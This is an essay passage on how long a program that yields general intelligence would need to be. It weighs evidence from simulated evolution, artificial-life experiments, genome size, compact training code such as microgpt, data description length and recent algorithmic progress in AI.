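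A designer might need far less computation than evolution used. Natural selection didn't favor only intelligence. Much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom think avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude of computation, but they know of no good basis for choosing among these figures. The improvements would also have to be written into the program. A smooth series of intelligence tests, for example, would speed up the search but make `fitness` longer.

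### Whether Earth was lucky

Shulman and Bostrom compare the hypothesis that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with the hypothesis that only one in 10^1000 does. Under either hypothesis, every evolved civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet, so we may not be able to infer from our own evolution which is true. If the second is true, a simulation of one Earth would almost certainly fail to produce human-level intelligence.

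The strength of this objection depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose that a fair coin decides how many people to create, each in a numbered room. Ten are created if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. All of them are in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then favors heads by the same factor, so the probability of heads is one half.

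Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the objection almost disappears. If intelligence evolves easily, there are about 10^1000 times as many observers like us as there would be if it were hard to evolve, and this outweighs almost any evidence that it is hard. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, one has to look at the biological record.

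Any luck that our existence required happened among our own ancestors, so it doesn't explain abilities that evolved separately on other branches. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. So do crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago. Salamon and colleagues also conclude that complex learning is fairly easy to evolve from a wormlike animal.

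Nervous systems arose before these branches split, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. The common ancestor may also have passed on something less visible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lines of animals, but they all use light-sensitive proteins from a family that the common ancestor already had. No other living species has reached the human level, although humans may have prevented that by killing off their nearest relatives and occupying the niche.

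The timing of evolution is also evidence about how many improbable steps intelligence required. Suppose it required n "hard steps" in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time t then grows in proportion to t^n. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have stayed habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among planets that complete the steps within 5.6 billion years, the fraction that do so as early as Earth is therefore about (4.5/5.6)^n. That is roughly a fifth for seven steps and about 3 in 10 billion for 100. Earth's timing is thus strong evidence against hundreds of hard steps, but it is consistent with a few, however hard each of those was.

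If intelligence rarely evolves, the search needs more computation, but the program barely grows. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists an estimate by the researcher Ege Erdil that selection effects could raise Cotra's figure by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10^47. Simulating a million planets instead of one takes an extra loop and a number in the code. Even 10^1000 planets would add only a few dozen bits, and a computer with finite but arbitrarily large power could simulate them all. No physical computer could, because the computation would far exceed Lloyd's limit for the observable universe.

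### The cost of a world

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objected that Cotra counts the animals' brains but leaves out their environment. Jennifer Lin, another critic, argued that rerunning evolution would take a complex environment, a large enough range of possible brains, and simulated bodies to connect the brains to the environment. The estimates Ahuja and Schmidt collected vary enormously.

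| What the estimate covers | Operations |
|---|---|
| Brains only (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| A simulated environment, in addition to the brains (Sempere) | 5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29 |
| All the computation that sunlight could have powered (Erdil) | 10^45 |
| The same sunlight, used as efficiently as a human body or brain uses energy (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10^40 or 6 × 10^40 |
| Every molecule on Earth (a blogger called meanderingmoose) | 10^60 |

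Erdil's figure assumes that living things compute at the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit. Ahuja and Schmidt thought this greatly overstated how efficiently living things compute, so they used the efficiency of people instead. They also tried to work out how simple a world could be and still produce intelligence, but made little progress.

That question affects program length as well as computing time. The laws of physics take little text, so a program that simulates a world from them could be very short, but it would run extremely slowly. A simplified world with food, obstacles and rivals runs much faster, but somebody has to write those features into the program, which makes it longer. Shulman and Bostrom expect that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. If so, the simulation that needs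 the least computing time wouldn't have the shortest program.

Like the dovetailer, even a successful simulation needs a way to pick out the intelligent creatures from the other organisms and then get them to cooperate.

### Self-replicating programs from random code

Researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial systems, have run small versions of this experiment for decades. Most started with a hand-written replicator. Thomas Ray used one in Tierra, a virtual computer where programs competed for memory and processor time, and some evolved into parasites on others. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that John Koza found self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search.

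In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a "soup" with 2^17 random programs of 64 bytes each, without adding a replicator or setting a goal. In every round, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, and split the result in two. The language, BFF, has ten instructions, and most byte values do nothing.

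In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves over their partners took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. One was a short loop that copied itself backwards, a byte at a time, which did no harm because its code read the same in both directions. Takeovers were about as common without random mutations, and only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover within the first 128 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

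Some of the same researchers have since weakened that explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that finds a self-replicator when it first appears, before it spreads. They then compared the soup with entirely random programs.

| Source of programs | Average number tested before the first self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
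| The interacting soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, with the frequencies that the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because programs can easily use it to start reading and writing exactly one program length apart. The soup changes only a byte or so in each program per round, so Knierim and colleagues also tried random changes at a similar rate. With the best byte frequencies, finding a replicator this way took between 0.5 and 1.9 million programs, which still beat the soup. With all bytes equally likely, it took 200 million or more. Replicators still need interaction to spread, but interaction isn't an especially good way to find them.

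One success in 29 million is about as likely as 25 coin tosses all landing heads, so a self-replicator in BFF is simple enough to turn up by chance. Choosing better byte frequencies improves the odds to those of about 17 tosses. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found no replicators in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, possibly because replicators in that language are too long to turn up by chance. The shortest one they could write by hand took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language.

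*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 experiments use a fixed interpreter. The interpreter can't evolve, and it is part of the program whose length we are counting.

A further experiment gave the programs something to calculate, because replication alone isn't intelligence. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) used 2^19 random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a simple processor with no multiplication instruction. They divided the programs among 32 regions, each with its own polynomial. A program that calculated its region's polynomial correctly became more likely to meet a partner, but it still had to copy itself.

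The abilities to self-copy and to solve polynomials evolved together. The earliest replicators filled all 32 of their bytes with copying instructions, which left no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved polynomials fell as these replicators spread. Later replicators used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so copying took only a few bytes and left room for arithmetic.

When 5% of meetings could involve a partner from anywhere in the population, solutions to easy polynomials spread between regions and became starting points for harder ones. Without such meetings, the programs solved nothing beyond straight lines. Assigning all 2^19 programs to a single polynomial didn't help much, even with partial credit for nearly correct answers. A short evolutionary program may therefore need a well-chosen set of tasks as well as a large population.

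Cicala and colleagues also tested a version of the system with copying built in, and it solved more of the harder polynomials. A programmer can supply copying in one line, so the origin of replication is not a problem for the short-program argument.

No artificial system has reproduced open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms without levelling off. Scale may be part of the reason. Testing the programs in one of Cicala and colleagues' runs took at most 8 × 10^14 instructions, about 10^26 times fewer than Cotra's total for evolution. But a larger computer wouldn't have removed the ceiling they reached, which they attribute to the 32-byte limit and to the programs' inability to cooperate on a task. The program can stay short if evolution needs only more room and time, but it gets longer with each unidentified feature of Earth that evolution also needs.

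### The length of the genome

The argument from the genome doesn't require rerunning evolution. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so takes 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Even at one bit per synapse, a list of 10^14 would be about 17,000 times longer than the genome. Identifying the neuron at the other end of each connection, out of some 86 billion, would take about 36 bits per synapse, or nearly 4 × 10^15 bits in total. Since the genome is too small to hold such a list, it has to contain rules for growing a brain that then learns.

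The number of synapses doesn't measure how much a brain knows, however. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, first compared the two figures directly, then added the correction that 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store no information. He still thinks people learn almost all their knowledge after birth, even on very conservative assumptions.

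Much of the genome has nothing to do with intelligence, and much of it may have no function. The parts that code for proteins make up about 1.5% of the genome, or 11 megabytes. That figure excludes the stretches that control when and where genes are active, which matter a great deal for building a brain. Everything that natural selection seems to preserve makes up roughly 10%, or 75 megabytes.

The human and chimpanzee genomes differ by about 35 million single letters, and perhaps half of those changes happened on the human side. Listing those 17.5 million positions and their new letters would take about 23 megabytes, leaving aside longer insertions and deletions. Most of the changes probably have no effect, so the ones that separate human intelligence from that of our common ancestor with chimpanzees would likely take up much less space. But those changes modified a brain that was already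 very capable.

All of these amounts are far more than a page of code. At the densities used earlier, from 35 bits a line for tightly encoded programs to 320 for ordinary text, the whole genome is equivalent to between 19 million and 170 million lines, and the protein-coding part alone to between 280,000 and 2.6 million. These figures are upper limits on the length needed, since a much shorter program might do the same job. The genome shows only that an intelligent being doesn't need trillions of lines of inherited instructions.

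This is in one respect stronger evidence than the argument from evolution, because the genome works with a modest amount of computation. Cotra estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^24 over 30 years. Biology therefore gives some rough points on the curve of k(x, y).

| What the program contains | Length | Operations needed to produce an adult mind |
|---|---|---|
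| An evolutionary loop and a world | Unknown, possibly short | 10^41 or more |
| A genome and a working cell | Up to 6 × 10^9 bits, plus the cell | About 10^24 |
| A list of an adult brain's connections | About 4 × 10^15 bits | None |

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls the gap between genome and brain the "genomic bottleneck". His group used artificial networks to test whether a short description can produce a useful brain. A small network stood in for the genome. Given labels for any two neurons in a larger network, it calculated the strength of the connection between them, so the group did not have to store the large network's weights. This method compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude. Before any further training, the large networks could perform almost as well as fully trained ones. The experiments support the idea that compact rules can encode innate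 skills, but they are weaker evidence about general intelligence because the tasks were narrow, such as recognising images.

### What the genome relies on

A genome needs a cell to read it, build proteins from it and divide, and each protein folds into shape under the laws of physics, without any instructions from the genome. The cell is therefore the reference machine that runs the genome. Running the same program on an ordinary computer would require an interpreter, whose length is the constant c in the invariance theorem, and nobody knows how long it would have to be. A human egg contains more than 10^16 atoms, so a list of their positions would be far longer than the genome. Nearly all of that detail is surely irrelevant, but no one has written down the part the interpreter would need.

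An engineer may be able to leave out most of the cell, because a computer program doesn't have to grow its own hardware, digest food or fight infections. The genome's 6 billion bits exclude the unknown amount of information the cell contributes in interpreting them, so they could be too low an estimate of the instructions for a whole human being. They could still be far too high an estimate for the parts that produce intelligence.

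A newborn also can't do most of what people mean by general intelligence. The eyes alone send the brain something like 10^7 bits per second, or 10^16 bits over 30 years, which is more than a million times the length of the genome. Much of this is repetitive, but people learn what the world contains from it. Observations made after the program starts don't count towards k(x, y), so the genome's length is still an upper limit, leaving aside the information in the cell. But this limit only applies to a program that gets experience as rich as a person's.

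Part of that experience is other people's knowledge. Humans 50,000 years ago had nearly the same genome as people today but no algebra or writing. Byrnes notes that in early culture, people had no reason to share ideas unless others were listening, and no reason to listen unless others were sharing. The programmers of an AI don't face this problem, because the ideas already exist. Salamon and colleagues point out that culture made whole communities more effective both through simple innovations, such as the scientific method and markets, and through a long accumulation of particular techniques, such as potato farming and Arabic numerals.

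### Brain size

If intelligence were a large collection of separate tricks, evolution would have had to find them one by one, and no simple mutation could have made an animal much more intelligent. Salamon and colleagues compare this to a telephone directory, where no simple edit to the first half produces the thousands of numbers in the second. If intelligence instead depends on a general method, more copies of the same brain structures should make an animal more intelligent. They cite research in which brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species.

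Genome length is consistent with this picture. Mice and humans have essentially the same number of base pairs, but a human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons, so the extra neurons evidently required little extra DNA. Brain size alone doesn't determine intelligence, though, since an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's. A correlation between brain size and intelligence also doesn't show how long the shared design is, because the instruction to copy a structure a thousand times is short whether the structure's description takes a thousand bits or a hundred million.

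Salamon and colleagues also mention evidence for special-purpose design. People are very good at ancient tasks such as seeing and finding their way, but poor at long mental arithmetic. When they think about abstract things, they often reuse abilities that evolved for something else, for instance by picturing the problem. This suggests that specific skills evolve more easily than general ones, and that a general intelligence can consist of many specific skills put to new uses. Such an intelligence might need a long program.

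### The genome as source code

The two biological arguments suggest different ways people might build an artificial intelligence. If evolution is the model, programmers write a simple search, which then discovers how intelligence works. Byrnes argues that the genome is a better counterpart to what programmers write. In his analogy, engineers take the place of evolution, the genome corresponds to the source code for training and running an AI system, a lifetime of learning corresponds to the training, and an adult's way of thinking corresponds to the trained system.

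He argues that automated search is best at finding programs that run quickly but are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm may take weeks to test once, which makes it impractical to search through millions of candidates. It is also simple enough for people to write, because it rests on a few general principles, such as that things seen before are likely to appear again. Engineers also designed aircraft without simulating the evolution of birds.

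Byrnes allowed for an exception in GPT-3, which had gained some ability to learn from the text it was given through training rather than a programmer's design. He didn't think this kind of learning would be enough for general intelligence.

If Byrnes is right about learning algorithms, the relevant program could be much shorter than the genome, partly because engineers can write some things more directly than cells can build them. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* gives the example of a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm, which a programmer can replace with one line that calculates a sine wave. For the same reason, Byrnes expects a program based on the brain's learning methods to eventually need far fewer than 10^24 operations to train. This expectation depends on assumptions he adopts for the sake of argument, including that the brain's method is understandable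 and differs fundamentally from today's neural networks.

Cotra is sceptical that researchers could quickly design anything as compact as the genome. A system with one adjustable number for each of the genome's 750 million bytes, running at 10^16 operations per second, would use each number about 13 million times a second. By her estimate, ordinary neural networks use each of theirs at most about a thousand times a second. Using so few adjustable numbers would require researchers to understand much more about how the system works, so a compact design could be possible long before anyone found one.

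Byrnes's own view of the brain also suggests a program longer than a page. He describes at least six subsystems that learn or process information in different ways, including separate ones for prediction, learning from rewards and replaying memories, and he expects a future AI to need most of them. Each might be simple, but nobody has written them all down and measured their total length in bits.

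## Code, data and weights in machine learning

Nobody has measured the brain's learning methods in bits, but programmers have written complete programs that train language models, the most general AI systems in late 2026, and the shortest fit on a few pages. But nearly all of a language model's knowledge comes from its training data, so the total length of the program depends mainly on whether the data are counted as part of it.

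### A language model in 200 lines

The programmer Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, spent years trying to reduce a language model to its essentials. Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt*, presented the result, a single file of 200 lines of plain Python that trains a small transformer and then generates text with it. An earlier version had 243 lines, according to *The Illustrated MicroGPT*. The main loop works roughly like this:

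```
for step in range(1000):
    tokens = encode(names[step])
    loss = 0
    for i in range(1, len(tokens)):
        p = predict(weights, tokens[:i])
        loss += -log(p[tokens[i]])
    gradient = backprop(loss / (len(tokens) - 1), weights)
    weights = adam(weights, gradient)
```

The training data is a list of 32,000 first names. `encode` turns each name into tokens. The 27 possible tokens are the 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name.

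Inside `predict`, the network represents each token and its position with 16 numbers, and calculates three more lists from them, called the query, the key and the value. Attention compares the query at the current position with the key at every position so far, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The network then averages the values, giving more weight to positions with higher results. This lets it give more weight to whichever letters help it predict what follows "emm". Two further layers of arithmetic turn the average into a probability for each of the 27 tokens.

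The loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If there are only three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second one comes next, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20.

The gradient measures how the loss would change if each number in the calculation rose slightly. For the scores behind those three probabilities, it is 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2. Subtracting these values from the scores raises the probability of the correct token from 0.3 to 0.56 and cuts the loss to 0.57. The program can't change the scores directly, so `backprop` works backwards through every addition and multiplication to find the gradient for each weight. Adam, the update rule, then shifts each weight against its gradient, in steps whose size depends on recent gradients.

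The network has 4,192 weights: 27 × 16 for tokens, 16 × 16 for positions, 4 × 16 × 16 for attention, 2 × 16 × 64 for the two further layers, and 16 × 27 for the final scores. Training takes about a minute on a laptop and reduces the loss from about 3.3 to 2.37, according to a summary on MarketNews. Guessing uniformly among the 27 tokens would give the starting loss, since ln 27 is 3.30. At 2.37, the network's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 11 equally likely tokens, and it can invent plausible names.

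At the densities used earlier, 200 lines take between 7,000 and 64,000 bits, or about 20,000 after ordinary compression. The file uses no outside libraries such as NumPy, but it imports Python's own functions for logarithms, exponentials and random numbers, and a strict count on a simple reference machine would include their code.

Karpathy writes that "everything else is just efficiency". Enlarging the network means changing a few numbers in the file, which adds a few dozen bits at most, but the running time quickly becomes impractical. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so 1,000 names of about seven tokens each need some 1.8 × 10^8 operations, and the laptop performs about 3 million a second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take a trillion years.

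### What larger programs add

Karpathy's *nanochat* trains a small chatbot that people can talk to in a web browser. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, put it at around 8,000 lines, mostly Python. It has since grown to about 15,000 lines, according to a third-party guide, *Nanochat*. Neither count includes PyTorch, the large numerical library that does most of the arithmetic. Willison reported that four hours of training on a rented machine with eight graphics processors, for about $100, produced a model that could hold a conversation. Karpathy later wrote, in *nanochat*, that training a model as capable as GPT-2 cost $72, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 itself in 2019.

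The code at a frontier laboratory is far longer again, and it serves several purposes.

| Added code | What it is for | Would unlimited computation replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Routines for graphics chips, and for dividing a model among thousands of them | Speed | Yes |
| Collecting, cleaning and selecting text | More learning from each token | Partly |
| Reinforcement learning environments, which set tasks and grade the results | Information about which actions succeed | Only if a short test can do the grading |
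| Code interpreters, search and other tools | Reliable calculation, and facts missing from the weights | The calculation, but not the facts |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, shows how much code can go into making a model fast. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists more than half a dozen methods that it and a similar model, Kimi K2, add to a plain transformer. In one of them, a layer contains 256 small networks called experts, plus one that every token uses, and a router sends each token to only eight of the 256. This lets the model have many more weights without a proportional increase in computation, but the router needs extra code to keep some experts from getting too many tokens.

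Mistakes in this code can ruin a training run. If each expert chooses which tokens to process, the workload is perfectly even, but the processing of one token can depend on later ones. Dwarkesh's *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* explains that the model then learns from information it won't have when people use it. Dwarkesh also heard that a number format caused trouble in the first attempts to train GPT-4. In the common 16-bit format, a program that adds 1 ten thousand times gets stuck at 2,048, because the next number the format can represent is 2,050. A slow program with exact arithmetic avoids this problem without extra code.

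Karpathy's remark about efficiency is therefore fair for the stage he wrote about, in which a model learns to predict text. It is less convincing for reinforcement learning environments. For example, a task to fix a bug includes the faulty code and tests for the fix, which contain information that a faster computer wouldn't supply.

### Counting the data

The weights of *microgpt*, stored as 64-bit Python numbers, take about 268,000 bits. The program starts its random number generator from a fixed seed, 42, so every run makes the same choices in the same order, as *How a GPT Works Line by Line* points out. Anyone can therefore recreate the weights from the program, the seed and the 1,000 names it trains on. Those names contain about 7,000 tokens at no more than 4.75 bits each, or about 33,000 bits. Counting the program as well, the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is at most about 53,000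 bits plus a constant, a fifth of their stored size.

Large models take more care to reproduce exactly, because the thousands of chips training them may finish their additions in a different order on each run. This changes the rounding and eventually the weights. Fixing the order slows training but adds little code.

At that scale, almost all of the bits are in the data. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If a good predictor can compress them to 3 bits each, they take about 5 × 10^13 bits, whereas 8,000 lines of code take about 800,000 bits after compression.

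Prequential coding measures such a total without storing the weights. The sender and receiver run the same learning program from the same seed. The sender encodes the next data item using the probabilities its program currently assigns, which takes −log₂ P bits for an item of probability P. The receiver decodes the item, and both programs then train on it, so their weights are always identical.

For example, a learner could predict the sequence 11101111 one bit at a time. After seeing n bits, s of which were ones, it assigns probability (s + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1.

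| Next bit | Probability the learner gave it | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1/5 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 4/6 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 5/7 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 7/9 | 0.36 |

The total is 6.17 bits, compared with 8 for the plain sequence. The sender could instead start by sending the finished model, which is that seven of the eight bits are ones. That takes 3.17 bits, since there are nine possible counts, and coding the sequence with a fixed probability of 7/8 for a one takes another 4.35. The total is higher, at 7.52 bits, because this method uses extra bits to send what the receiver could have learned from the data.

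Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier's *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) compared the two approaches for neural networks, using the labels of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. Without a model, the labels take 166,000 bits. Sending a trained network's weights took hundreds of millions of bits, so by that count the network had compressed nothing. With prequential coding, the labels took about 45,000 bits.

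Language models can compress more than text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, 2023) tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text. Chinchilla reduced patches of photographs to 43% of their original size and recorded speech to 16%, better than standard formats designed for pictures (59%) and sound (30%). However, the weights take up about 140 gigabytes and each test used only one gigabyte of data, so the weights and compressed data together are far larger than the original files.

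Most of the bits in a training text record arbitrary choices of wording that the model doesn't need. Subtracting the final loss from the average loss during training gives a rough idea of how much the model learned per token, and Finzi and colleagues' simpler estimate of epiplexity uses the same idea. Suppose Kimi K2's loss averaged 3.0 bits per token over its 15.5 trillion training tokens and ended at 2.9. The learned structure would then be about 1.6 × 10^12 bits, which is about 3% of the compressed text and over 200 times the length of the human genome.

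Salamon's k(x, y) counts only the initial program, so one could treat the text on the web as experience that a 200-line learner gathers after it starts. But that text records the discoveries of many generations of people, so a short program that becomes intelligent by reading it is weaker evidence for the claim than one that becomes intelligent in an ordinary environment.

### Replacing human data with computation

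AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess without any human games by playing against itself, starting with the rules and random weights. After each game, it adjusted its network to predict the winner and the moves its search had preferred, which made the next search stronger. It played 44 million games in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate them, and overtook Stockfish, then a leading chess program, after about four hours. Because AlphaZero generated these games itself, they add nothing to its description length.

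A computer can run a program and check its output, much as the exact rules of chess decide who won. *Absolute Zero* (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train a language model that sets itself problems about short programs, such as working out what input gives a certain output. The training rewards the model most for setting problems that it solves only occasionally, and not at all for those that it always or never solves. Its first example was a program that returns its input unchanged. With no other problems from people, a model of 7 billion weights gained about 10 points on average across tests of programming and mathematics, slightly more than similar models had gained from tens of thousands of human-selected examples.

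*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) applied the idea to real software. One model both inserted faults into existing programs and learned to repair them. Its score on a standard set of repair tasks rose by about 10 points without any human descriptions of faults. The training still required existing software, and the models in both experiments had already learned from enormous amounts of human text, so neither experiment shows that a language model could have reached the same performance from random weights.

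Reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade has since become a large part of how laboratories train their best models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss doesn't reflect this stage at all, because it measures how well a model predicts text beforehand. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index that combines many tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

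Computation can replace a lot of human data where a short program can check success. In mathematics, the axioms and a proof checker are short, so an unlimited search could in principle find proofs without using human ones. Particular facts, such as the layout of a hospital, still have to come from observation or people.

### Learning rules found by computer

A program could be shorter still if it contained a search for a learning method instead of the method itself. AutoML-Zero, a Google project that Esteban Real and colleagues published in 2020, started from empty programs. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction and learned from the right answer. An evolutionary search changed these parts at random, using only basic mathematical operations such as adding and multiplying lists of numbers.

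Good programs are extremely rare in this space: even for a trivial task, as few as one in 10^12 random candidates may work. The search still found small neural networks that learned using gradients, and it added improvements that researchers already knew, such as averaging the weights over time. When distinguishing pairs of categories in the photographs Blier and Ollivier used, the best program it found was right 84.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a simple hand-designed network. That was impressive for a search that started from nothing, but far below the best image classifiers of the time.

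A group at DeepMind went much further in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025). An agent that learns from rewards needs a rule for updating its predictions and choices after each experience. Researchers normally write this rule by hand. The DeepMind group used a second neural network to produce it, trained many agents with it in different games, and calculated how to change the second network so that the agents would earn more reward.

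The resulting rule, Disco57, beat every published rule on the 57 Atari games the search had used, and also did well on games it hadn't. A search over 103 environments produced an even better rule. Finding Disco57 took 1,024 processor cores about 64 hours, or at most about 10^22 operations, and roughly as much play as three ordinary experiments on the full set of games. Byrnes had argued that learning algorithms take too long to test for automated search to be practical. The search for Disco57 avoided this problem by using gradients to improve one rule continuously, whereas evolution would have had to test millions of candidates separately.

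Disco57 consists of weights, so it can't be printed on a page as a short rule. Its Kolmogorov complexity is at most the combined length of the search code, the random seed and the games, plus a constant. Atari cartridges held up to about 16 kilobytes each, so all 57 games take less than a megabyte. But the search relied on people to choose the agent network and the quantities the rule could use. Disco57 shows that computation can replace some of a learning algorithm's hand-written code, but leaves open how much of the rest it could replace.

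Language models now also propose improvements to training methods. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the best versions. METR warns that such contributions are hard to compare with human effort, and that people mostly report the successes.

### Methods and computation in recent progress

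In late 2026, the best models prove long-standing conjectures in mathematics, find serious security flaws in software, and often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are trained in much the same way as *microgpt*, but at a vastly larger scale and with reinforcement learning added. How much of the difference in ability is due to more computation, and how much to better methods?

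OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes pretraining as building a compressor. It reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen in training. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the actual next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

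*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

More computation at a steady pace would normally produce the opposite pattern. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). For a model with N weights that learns from D tokens, the loss was about

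L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28.

With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes a hundred times as much computation and reduces the loss to 1.81, but another hundredfold increase in computation only reduces it to 1.75. Later researchers revised the formula's constants but not its general shape. These losses are for a different kind of text, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

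The sudden fall in 2026 therefore suggests better methods, better data, a jump in computation, or some combination. OpenAI mostly credits long-term investments in research and computing power, and to a smaller extent automation, but doesn't say how much each contributed. gw (2026) similarly suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that when it solved the problem, two years of research and unused computing power took effect almost at once. This seems to explain the timing well, although gw doesn't claim to be sure of it.

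Part of the pattern could come from the measurements. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi mentions a worry that the figures don't correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens. If a new method represents the same code with 10% fewer tokens, an equally good predictor's loss per token is about 11% higher, so a real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o might not show. Zvi also notes that the set of unseen text was small, but doubts that measurement problems explain the graph's shape.

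The measure leaves out a great deal in any case. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's figures, gives these examples:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four, but o1 and o3 had learned to reason at length before answering. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a related hypothesis from METR researchers, that models differ in how well they use many tokens of output. This might explain why the loss broke its trend in 2026 when two capability indexes didn't.

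The NanoGPT speedrun shows more directly how far methods can replace computation. Programmers compete to train a model of 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* reports that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. One early record introduced Muon, a rule for updating the weights that takes about a dozen more lines of code than a basic one, and Kimi K2 was later trained with a version of it. METR (2026) cautions that the list of records includes only the ideas that worked, and that the methods that work best on small models may differ from those that work best on large ones.

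The speedrun gives a small part of the curve of k(x, y). A programmer can reach its fixed level of performance by adding code for better methods or by running the original program 31 times longer. With enormous computing power, the better methods would be unnecessary.

Estimates for large models point the same way. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, in which the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At that rate, two years of progress cuts the computation by a factor of 8 to 16. The company Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the operations. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. In that case, the savings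 don't come mainly from extra lines of code, and a full count would have to include the information that people, or other models, put into choosing and writing the data.

### The scaling hypothesis and the bitter lesson

According to the scaling hypothesis, which the writer Gwern Branwen set out in a 2020 essay of that name, general intelligence emerges when simple neural networks become large enough and train on enough varied data. On this view, a large enough network will learn abilities such as reasoning because they help it predict its data, so programmers don't need to design them separately.

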